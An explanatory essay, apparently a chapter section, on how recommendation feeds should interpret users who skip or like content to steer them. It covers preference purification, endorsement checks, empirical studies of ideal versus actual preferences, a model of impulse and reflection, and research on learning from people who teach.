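In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people generally have consistent underlying preferences to recover. They criticise "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. A designer who discounts a viewer's impulsive choices to find her reflective preference is doing something similar.

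Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They argue that he might still choose this way if he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, with nothing else about him changed. This superhuman Joe would know exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but reasoning may not settle how much weight to give each. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. In that case, the ordinary Joe has no hidden preference that removing his errors would reveal.

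In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than people who chose after lunch. Being hungry now is a poor reason to choose an unhealthy snack for next week, but that doesn't show whether the unhealthy choice or the healthy one was the mistake.

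The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that some cases are clear. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it is reasonable to conclude that he would really rather have fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regrets can depend on his situation. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted that. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked. The woman is like Joe at the mirror when she rates her viewing the next day, and like Joe in the cafeteria when she is ten minutes into a clip.

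This is a good argument against trusting the next day's ratings merely because she made them calmly, but it doesn't show that she lacks a settled view about gossip. She rejects the clips both on reflection the next day and while scrolling, when they are right in front of her, and wavers only once one is playing. She also imposed the restriction on herself, whereas economists impose purified preferences from outside. If she also spent her evenings "liking" gossip to bring it back, Infante and colleagues would have a much stronger case that she has no single view.

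Another defence of purification does not rely on the inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual attitudes. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, but still intends to have cake. Changing one intention would make him coherent. But caring slightly less about his health might also make him coherent, and in that case the definition gives no unique answer.

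Infante and colleagues object less to what they call regularisation, in which economists tidy data to fit a model without claiming to have found hidden truths. If a model of unemployment gives every worker one home, an economist has to choose one for a worker who has two. A feed likewise has to put videos in some order, and its designer could treat the woman's 5 and 4 as working figures.

The designer must still decide whether one ranking should hold at all times. A feed, for example, might use the same ranking all day or a different one late at night. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches to welfare differ mainly on a similar point. Some require preferences that don't vary with context, while others defer to consumers' own choices.

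### Checking for endorsement

None of these theories yields a single decisive test, but together they suggest some practical checks.

A designer can ask about the preference at different times, such as in the morning, late at night, just after a clip and the next day. If the woman wants fewer clips each time, the designer doesn't have to decide which of her moods reflects her true preference. If she wants documentaries by day and gossip at night, she may simply have different preferences for different situations, and the feed can serve both. Serving both would be a mistake only if, during the day, she also wanted to change what she watches at night.

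The designer could also check whether she still wants documentaries after learning how the feed chooses videos, what it would show instead of gossip, and how much it may have encouraged her to want them. If she loses interest, the aspiration probably came from other people or from the feed itself.

Her endorsement should also last once she has tried what she endorses. She could use the feed she says she wants for two weeks, then say whether to keep it. Watson's account implies that if she hardly ever opened a documentary, that would be evidence against her valuing them. An aspirant should be given more time, because she expected to be bored at first, and it makes more sense to ask her whether the effort still seems worthwhile. A long trial may also create the taste it is meant to test, so the designer should record her early answers separately.

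The remaining check is whether she affirms the preference when no one is watching, and it is easy to get wrong. The woman would stop steering in a private mode that records nothing, but this is no evidence against endorsement, because the feed would not be learning from her. The designer has to hide her likes and history from other people while the feed continues to learn from that data.

A preference can pass most of these checks and still be bad. Huck believes he should turn Jim in even when there is nobody around to impress. He comes closest to failing the check on experience when, after lying to protect Jim, he asks himself whether he would feel any better if he had given him up, and decides he would feel just as bad. The checks concern whether someone endorses a preference. Experiments are needed to find out whether such preferences predict what serves people, and whether a system may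 override them is a question of autonomy.

Suppose a designer tries the checks on the woman and on a man who skips sitcoms and "likes" philosophy lectures.

| Check | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Different moods | Wants fewer clips each time, though she hesitates just after watching one | Wants lectures when he is at work and sitcoms every evening |
| Information | Still wants documentaries | Loses some interest on learning that the feed began suggesting lectures after an accidental click |
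| Experience | Opens most documentaries and keeps the new feed, but asks for an occasional clip | Opens two lectures in two weeks and asks for the sitcoms back |
| No human audience | Goes on skipping clips | Stops "liking" lectures once his colleagues can't see his likes |

The woman passes this test, so the designer has good reason to put documentaries first and include the occasional clip she asks for. The man seems to care more about his colleagues thinking he watches lectures than about watching any, so he fails it. The designer could keep his likes visible to his colleagues but stop the feed from learning from those likes.

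## Testing whether reflective preferences predict what serves people

The woman who skips gossip clips endorses her preference for documentaries, but she could be wrong about what is good for her. A month of documentaries might leave her bored and no better informed. Researchers have begun to test whether people are better off with what they want on reflection. They give some people what draws them in and others what they say they would ideally choose.

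### What would count as evidence

Clicks alone can't show whether reflective preferences predict what serves people. If documentaries get fewer clicks than gossip, people may prefer gossip or may just find it hard to resist. Researchers therefore look at later satisfaction, regret, continued use and willingness to pay, but each of these can mislead.

People may say they are satisfied with a documentary because they think they ought to be. The risk is greater when researchers ask about ideals before satisfaction, because the same self-image could produce both answers. People's ideals would then predict their ratings whether or not documentaries did them any good.

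Regret is lopsided because she can regret an hour of gossip that she watched, but can hardly regret missing a funny clip that the feed never showed her. A feed of only worthy videos might produce very little regret while making her evenings duller.

People may keep using social media out of habit. *Bonsai* (2025) cites experiments in which people reported better well-being after leaving social media, and research suggesting that about one in four people worldwide shows signs of problematic or addictive use. Still, retaining users doesn't always conflict with satisfying them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention.

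Willingness to pay seems to be a more demanding test, at least when the money is real, but people also pay for things they only hope to use. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) cites a study of gym members who chose flat-fee contracts when paying per visit would have cost them less. Someone might likewise pay for a feed of lectures and never watch one.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

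The largest direct test is *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, participants rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later, then answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

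The researchers chose 10 articles, favouring those on which the two answers differed most. For each article they trained two random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted how much a person would actually want to read the article, and the other predicted how much they would ideally want to. Both used the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles as inputs.

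In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated those 42 articles, and a program then recommended one of the remaining 10. Some participants got the article that the models predicted they would actually most want, some got the one they would ideally most want, and the rest got one at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. For many people the top article was the same under both models, so the comparison between actual and ideal preferences uses only the 2,504 people for whom it differed.

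| Outcome | Article people would actually want | Article people would ideally want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
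| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ratings are averages on seven-point scales. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including people who would have turned it down, so the ratings after reading don't come only from willing readers. Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. The one that failed was that reading the articles people actually wanted would make them more eager to read similar ones.

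People enjoyed the ideal articles less but felt better off for having read them. Anyone who thinks a feed serves people by giving them pleasure could cite this experiment in favour of following impulse. Khambatta and colleagues put more weight on feeling better off and on time well spent, which seems reasonable, since readers can take their enjoyment into account when they consider whether an article made them better off. But this weighting is a judgement about welfare, which designers can't derive from the data.

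The payment result is weaker than it looks. The difference is 35 cents a month, nobody actually paid, and the researchers counted any answer above $15 as $15. In their pilot study, almost half of participants said they would pay nothing.

The result on feeling better off is larger, but reading the articles hardly affected it. The gap between the two groups was 0.69 points before reading and 0.71 points afterwards. People may be good at forecasting what will benefit them, or they may have answered both questions from a general belief that some articles are good for you. For example, the ideal-preference model tended to recommend personal finance tips where the other model recommended a paternity scandal. A reader could report being better off for the tips without saving any money. Asking people a month later whether they had used the tips would help to separate these explanations.

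Khambatta and colleagues also didn't test a reflective feed against a commercial one. They trained the actual-preference model on what people said they actually wanted, so both models learned from self-reports. A platform with years of viewing records might be much better at finding what a person can't resist.

The conflict between the two preferences was also fairly mild. When the researchers simulated recommendations for people in the training study, the ideal articles scored 15 points higher than the others on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference. The woman, who watches a clip for two and a half times as long as a documentary, might face a harder trade-off. On the other hand, the predictions were rough. The model's top choice was among a person's own top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random picks. Khambatta and colleagues expect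 a company with more data to see larger effects.

### Whether people watch what they ask for

Khambatta and colleagues could require people to read the article, but people using a feed can ignore what it shows them. A designer who follows people's ideals may therefore fill their feeds with things they are glad to see but never open.

Milkman and colleagues found some evidence of this among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Each customer kept an ordered list of films and could hold three discs at a time for as long as they liked. When they returned one, the company sent the next film on the list. Customers were thus choosing what to watch later when they made the list, and what to watch now when they picked a disc off the shelf.

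To measure how worthy a film was, the researchers had 145 volunteers rate 500 films both as things one should watch, for their long-term benefits, and as things one wants to watch, for immediate pleasure. They used these ratings and features such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the company's library. They then examined 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

Customers kept worthier films slightly longer, by about 2% for each standard deviation towards the "should" end. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they returned the later rental first 13.3% of the time if the earlier one was worthier and 11.3% of the time if it was less worthy.

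Milkman and colleagues attribute the delays to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. A customer might also have a good reason to hold on to a serious film, such as waiting for an evening when she is in the mood. When the researchers asked 121 people why they had returned films out of order in this way, 64.5% said that the lighter film had appealed to them more at the time, and 31.4% said that they were saving the serious one. The delays also shrank as customers rented more films, which the researchers would not expect if delaying were sensible.

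If the researchers are right, this is evidence that people's plans poorly predict what they will pick on a given night, but much weaker evidence that the plans are bad. As customers gained experience of their own procrastination, they didn't order fewer documentaries. They ordered slightly worthier films, though that trend wasn't significant, and they seem to have learned to watch what they had ordered. The rental records can't show whether they were glad they did, or even whether they played a disc before returning it. Since strangers scored the films, a customer who loves war films may have ordered *Kokoda Frontline* purely for fun.

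In a much smaller study, people readily watched what they had asked for. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension prompts them to refine these preferences while they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to add video games to the list of things to avoid. When it is unclear whether a video matches a preference, the extension prompts the user to decide.

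The extension then steers YouTube on the user's behalf. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable videos, plays them in a background tab and likes them, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend similar ones. It can also insert wanted videos into the feed and remove unwanted ones.

Barua and colleagues gave the full system to eight people. Another seven got a version without the prompts, in which they had to manage their preferences on a separate page and press a button whenever they wanted to steer the feed again. Participants did up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

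With the full system, videos that matched what people wanted more of made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time. With the simpler system, they made up 20.3% and 21.0%. The difference in feed share is unsurprising, since the full system steered more often and could insert videos directly. Viewing time is more informative because people could swipe past anything. With the full system, the requested videos took up a larger share of viewing time than of the feed, so people weren't just tolerating them.

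However, these people had mostly asked for things they would enjoy anyway, such as the Champions League, New York restaurants and the history of the Beatles. Watching these takes little self-control, so *Compass* is better evidence that people will watch what they ask for than that they will watch what they aspire to.

The study is also weak evidence that participants benefited. People with the full system felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent and purposeful scrolling, but those differences could easily be due to chance. With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a real benefit. Barua and colleagues, who recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, call their results suggestive.

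### What a feed built on stated preferences contains

Users' ideals can also change a feed's content, with effects the users may not have intended. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided 10 coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal news feed. The researchers then interviewed people who had engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but had given that type of news no more than one coin.

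In the interviews, each participant chose one of three invented characters, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that character from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers scored how closely each feed matched a ranking of the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received, giving most weight to the top of the list. They also scored feeds that a computer had assembled at random.

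The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations), because participants tended to put popular posts low or leave them out. If their ideals had been unrelated to engagement, their feeds should have matched the ranking about as well as random ones did. For news of this kind, ranking by engagement may therefore match people's ideals less well than shuffling the posts.

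That conclusion needs several qualifications. Kim and colleagues left out the four people in their survey who showed no conflict between what they valued and what they engaged with, so the result applies only to people with such a conflict. The engagement data came from Facebook users in general, whereas a real feed would predict each person's own reactions. Participants were also designing for somebody else, which the researchers intended to reduce the pressure to look virtuous. Participants mostly found the feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking, but they judged them just after making them, and nobody went on to use them.

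Four of the 20 built feeds much like an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but couldn't tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones, and ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. Their ideals were the same as other people's, but a learner that copied their choices would have served those ideals badly.

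In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), so engagement is some guide to what people say they want. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list.

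The researchers then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in what the tweets' authors expressed and in what readers felt. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

The simulated timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement-based one. The people in Kim and colleagues' study kept a better balance, with feeds that mixed political perspectives about as much as the engagement ranking did, perhaps because people value balance more when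 they choose for someone else.

The side effect may be avoidable. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, so tweets often tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they broke ties against hostile tweets instead, hostility towards the other side fell sharply, and readers no longer saw more from their own side. The small pool of about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, may also have contributed to the original result, because it may have included few polite tweets from political opponents. But the researchers chose the new rule for ties, so a designer who adopted it would be adding a view about what is good for public debate to the reader's view of what she wants to see.

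### From stated ideals to steering

Most of these researchers asked people for their preferences, and none followed people who expressed a reflective preference by steering a feed themselves. The film customers came fairly close, since they arranged what they could choose from later, but they did it with a list and weren't trying to teach an algorithm. Users of *Compass* stated what they wanted and left much of the steering to software. Applying the results to the woman therefore means assuming that her skips express the same sort of preference she would state if asked.

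In some ways her skips may be better evidence than a statement. She has to give something up to skip a clip, which she doesn't when she states a preference, and she reacts to each clip as it appears, so she doesn't have to foresee what will turn up in her feed. People also state their ideals badly. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they wanted. Some then wrote a second description on their own, while others answered questions from an AI interviewer. People liked the feeds from their unaided second descriptions no better than the feeds from their first. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the old one. If a single question captures ideals so poorly, experiments that rely on one may underestimate how well a person's real ideals would serve them.

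Some evidence also suggests that people's deliberate actions on a platform reflect their stated values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They calculated how closely people's ranking of values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30). The values that X's algorithm amplified tended to be ones they ranked lower (−0.15).

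Likes and reposts also correlated with people's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Replies barely did, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. Since people commonly steer with likes and follows, this is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants to learn from steering. But these figures come from only 149 people over a single day, and many of the likes were probably naive. A post can also match someone's values without doing them any good.

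Khambatta and colleagues' experiment supports giving weight to people's ideals, but people don't always steer towards their ideals. If the results apply to the gambler at all, they support showing him fewer of the betting videos he "likes". A designer therefore has to establish that someone is steering towards an ideal before relying on the experiment.

A platform could test this more directly by finding people who skip things to change their feeds and who endorse the preference behind the skipping. It could randomly give half of them a feed that takes the skips at face value and the other half a feed that corrects for them. After a month, it could compare how the two groups rated what they had watched, let everyone try the other feed, and see which one they chose to keep. The researchers would also need to record how much each group skipped, because people with the corrected feed would probably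 notice that gossip kept coming back and skip even more of it. Missing those clips would be one of the correction's drawbacks for them.

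## Choosing a statistical model of steered behaviour

A month-long trial is slow, and in the meantime the designer still needs some way to turn the woman's behaviour into a ranking. Suppose that last week her feed offered her 20 gossip clips and 20 documentaries. She opened 2 of the clips and watched for 10 minutes each time. She opened 18 of the documentaries and watched each for 4 minutes. (The log is invented, like the rest of her story.)

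| Reading | Clips | Documentaries | Resulting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | 1.0 minute per clip offered | 3.6 minutes per documentary offered | Documentaries |
| Corrected | 9.0 minutes per clip, if she weren't steering | 3.6 minutes | Clips |
| Two-motive | Seldom chosen, but hard to leave | Usually chosen, and easier to leave | Mostly documentaries, with an uncertain number of clips |

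The face-value figures are simple averages. Twenty minutes over 20 clips is 1 minute per clip, and 72 minutes over 20 documentaries is 3.6 minutes per documentary.

The corrected reading depends heavily on guesses about what she would do if she weren't steering, which the log doesn't show. The table assumes that she would open 18 of the 20 clips, as she does with documentaries, and that she would watch the ones she skipped for as long as the two she opened. But she may have opened those two because they looked unusually good. If she would have watched the other 16 for only 4 minutes each, the corrected figure falls from 9 minutes to 4.2, only slightly above the figure for documentaries.

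If a user acts from both reflection and impulse, her decision to open something is evidence of what she wants on reflection, and the time she then spends on it is mostly evidence of impulse. To infer more than that, the designer needs a model of how the two motives interact.

### Separating impulse from reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues, who came up with the party guest and the potato chips, provide such a model. A person meets a stream of items, which might be posts or videos or, in the woman's case, successive minutes of gossip. Four numbers describe what happens:

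- v̄ is the average value of an item to her on reflection, for as long as she still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more on reflection.
- p is the probability that an item catches her impulse, so that she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

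While she still wants more, she gains v̄ − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. Adding the two stages gives the expected value of a visit, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If E[S] comes out negative, she does better to stay away, and both quantities are then zero.

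A platform can measure the length of a visit but not its value, and very different people can produce the same length. Here are two invented viewers, both with v̄ = 3 and W = 1:

| | q | p | Minutes she wants | Minutes impulse adds | Total | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented viewer | 8/9 | 1/2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Tempted viewer | 1/2 | 8/9 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −4 |

Average viewing time can't distinguish these two, but it helps to know whether they start watching at all. The contented viewer has every reason to open clips, while the tempted viewer should leave them alone, as the woman mostly does. (Strictly, the model predicts that a tempted viewer opens none, so the woman's two clips have to count as slips, or as clips that she expected to be better than usual.)

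Her refusals still don't show that she finds gossip worthless. People may stay away because v̄ is lower than W, or because p is too high. With the tempted viewer's q and p, refusing clips would be sensible even if each minute she wanted were worth four times the alternative.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they actually stayed. If the woman says she wanted 2 minutes of gossip and she watched for 10, impulse added 8 minutes. Solving p/(1 − p) = 8 gives p = 8/9. Satisfaction surveys can also help. If satisfaction rises with visit length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

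Without such questions, engineers can easily misread their own trials. If v̄ stays at 3 and q at 1/2, and a platform raises p from 0 to 3/4 by making its clips steadily more moreish, the average visit grows from 2 minutes to 5. This looks like success, but the visit's value to the viewer falls from 4 to 1. When p reaches 4/5, visits last 6 minutes and are worth nothing. If p rises any further, the viewer stops visiting altogether, and the engineers lose their most engaged user.

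Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising watch time comes close to maximising value if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But watch time can mislead even when impulse plays no part, because people may spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on a short one that would have served them better.

The model equates a person's reflective preference with their actual preference. A designer has to justify that assumption separately, since it would serve Huckleberry Finn badly. The model also leaves out steering, because the content doesn't respond to the viewer's behaviour. The tempted viewer refuses clips only because she would stay too long, not because of what the feed would show her next week.

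Shirali adds a learner that revises its estimate of the viewer's type each time she opens or skips something, so she may refuse a clip that would have been well worth opening on its own. His model of the viewer reduces to that of Kleinberg and colleagues if the length of a stay follows a geometric distribution. Types in his model belong to sessions, not people. For example, a fan of a distracting singer may want calm music while working and the singer while relaxing. A designer who pooled both sessions into one log might mistake this for inconsistent preferences.

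### Testing with a clip that doesn't count

Even if the model includes both motives, the designer may not know how many clips to show, because three explanations could fit the woman's log. She may dislike clips, she may find them tempting but want none, or she may want a few and skip most of them because the feed would otherwise send her too many.

Suppose the designer first gives these explanations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. All three account for the skipping about equally well, so the skips don't change the probabilities. Her long viewing helps more to distinguish them, because someone who dislikes clips would seldom watch one for 10 minutes. The designer puts the chance of that at 0.1 if she dislikes clips and 0.8 under either of the other explanations.

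By Bayes' rule, the designer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what was observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.04, 0.24 and 0.24, which rescale to about 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of long viewing | Probability after the log | Chance of opening a clip that doesn't count | Probability after she opens it |
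|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes clips | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tempted, but wants none | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Wants a few | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The log makes dislike unlikely but leaves the other two explanations equally likely. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate them, because both give long viewing the same probability. If she watched another hundred clips for 10 minutes each, the designer could rule out dislike altogether but still couldn't tell temptation from wanting a few.

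The designer could break the tie by offering her a clip with a label saying that the feed won't learn from it. The label removes her reason to refuse if she wants a few clips and skips them only to control the feed, but not if she wants none. When she opens the clip, the probability that she wants a few rises to 0.81. If she had left it unopened, the probability that she wants none would have risen to about 0.76.

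This could change what the designer does. Suppose the value to her of including an occasional clip in her feed is 1 if she wants a few, −2 if she wants none, and 0 if she dislikes clips, since she'd skip it. The expected value of including it then rises from about −0.46 before the test to about +0.45 after she opens the labelled clip.

The conclusion depends on the assumed chances. She may give in to temptation more easily if nothing she watches will affect her feed. If someone who is tempted but wants none had a 0.6 chance of opening the clip, instead of 0.2, the final probabilities would be about 0.40 for wanting none and 0.60 for wanting a few. The occasional clip would then have a negative expected value again. It would help the designer to ask her the next day whether she was glad she opened it.

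The calculation also leaves out the possibility that she wants a great many clips and is skipping them to hide her taste from someone who shares her account. That would predict both long viewing and opening a clip that doesn't count, so these observations couldn't distinguish this explanation from her wanting a few.

The test also works only if she believes the label. If a company learned from the clip anyway, people would soon stop trusting its labels. People already create something like this label for themselves. Several participants in the music-player study by Cen and colleagues said they used a browser's "Incognito" mode to keep some activity out of their records.

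### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A designer may correct for steering when the person isn't steering. Milli and Dragan studied the equivalent mistake in robots, which can wrongly assume that a person is or isn't teaching them.

In their grass example, suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and a person takes the pavement. A literal person would do that half the time if grass were allowed and every time if it weren't, so a robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one in three. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic, and so is teaching it, concludes that grass is certainly not allowed. If the person was only out walking, that robot has become certain on weak evidence. Failing to recognise real teaching is a milder mistake, because it only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

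Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the human and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the combinations are:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot assumes no teaching.
3. The person doesn't teach, and the robot assumes no teaching.
4. The person doesn't teach, and the robot assumes teaching.

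The proof has three steps. A robot that assumes the person is teaching responds optimally to a teacher, so no other robot does better with a teacher. A teacher chooses her actions to suit a robot that assumes no teaching, so she does at least as well with that robot as someone who isn't teaching does. A robot that assumes no teaching responds optimally to someone who isn't teaching, so no other robot does better with that person.

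They then tested this on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others were also promised the points that a second person would score after watching them. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and loop back over safe tiles to make the rules clear.

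Simulated robots then inferred the rules from these routes. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that people were teaching hurt performance significantly more than wrongly assuming that they weren't. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching, though that difference wasn't significant.

This seems to be partly because people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. In a simulation where only 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. At 90%, the robot that assumed teaching would still have been the more accurate of the two, so real teachers must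 depart from the model in other ways too.

A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' routes much better than either did alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the rules. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example in which a person has one of two goals and can take three actions. Two of the actions each reveal the goal, while the third fits both. A model can predict well by getting the frequency of the revealing actions right, but the robot could interpret those anyway. Inference depends on how the model treats the ambiguous action, and a model that predicts worse overall may treat that action better. In the woman's log, the ambiguous action is skipping a clip. An engineer could improve a model's accuracy by predicting which documentaries she will open, and still misinterpret her skips.

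If a feed's designer wrongly assumes that a man who skips gossip out of boredom is trying to teach the system, the feed will show him gossip he never wanted. If the designer wrongly takes at face value a woman who skips clips she enjoys so that the feed will show her documentaries, she misses an occasional clip but still gets the documentaries. That is a reason to start from the face-value reading and correct it only where there is specific evidence of steering.

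However, Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't fully apply to feeds. A platform that earns money from viewing time doesn't share the woman's payoff. The proof also assumes that teaching helps a robot that takes people literally, but people steer feeds using what *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* calls "folk theories" of how algorithms work. Someone who watches a beard-cutting tutorial hoping to be shown sport may do worse than if they had behaved naturally.

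Later work makes a stronger case for assuming that people teach. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) paired artificial teachers with artificial learners. When the teacher taught deliberately and the learner took this into account, the pair achieved a perfect combined score for inferring goals and reaching them. A naive teacher and a literal learner scored 0.82 and took twice as long to learn to reach the goals. But programmed teachers teach as their designers intend, so this result doesn't address the difficulty with real people.

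Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the assumption on different grounds. They point out that a robot that takes people literally can leave them unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks and have already stacked one block on another. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

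A person who wants A puts a block at the side. The literal robot calculates that someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so the move only doubles the odds on A. If the robot initially gave A less than a one-in-three chance, it still rates B as more likely and completes B. The person can't prevent this, since a block on top would also lead to B. A robot avoids this problem if it assumes that the person is teaching it. Someone who wanted B, and knew that the robot was guessing their goal, would have put the block on top to rule out A, so the robot concludes that the person wants A.

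Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot becomes more responsive to people if it assumes they are teaching it, and that this gives them more control over it even if its model of them is inaccurate. They prove that such a robot determines the goal immediately, but only for a special class of tasks in which a single move can reveal the goal.

Feeds need this less, because people can repeat their choices. Suppose the learner starts with a one-in-five chance that the woman wants documentaries, and the odds double each time she picks one over a clip. After three choices, the odds are two to one in favour of documentaries. But she has to give up a clip each time, and if gossip lovers made the same choices as often as she does, repeating them would not change the odds.

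### Changing the algorithm when people steer

So far the algorithm has stayed the same while the designer interprets the data. Cen and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when a platform uses data from people who steer to change the algorithm. In their model, the platform commits to an algorithm and a list of user types, and the user knows both when choosing how to behave. The platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each response and, in simple cases, settles on the type that best fits the behaviour. The user cares only about the eventual results, so waiting a month before using the data wouldn't discourage steering.

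Steering can benefit both the viewer and the platform. Suppose the horror fan's platform, with its three types of viewer, has 20 horror films and 20 comedies, and he likes 15 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If he clicks on everything he likes, the platform shows him an even mixture and he clicks on 62.5% of it. If he ignores the comedies, it shows him almost nothing but horror and he clicks on about 75%. The platform also earns more, because it profits from every click.

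In this example, the platform can never lose from his steering while its algorithm stays the same. He steers only if it brings him more of what he likes, and every film he likes and clicks on is also a click for the platform. More generally, Cen and colleagues prove that steering can't hurt a platform whose interests are exactly the same as the user's, and that it can help when their interests are sufficiently aligned. The woman's interests differ too much from her platform's for this to apply, because her steering replaces 10-minute visits with 4-minute ones.

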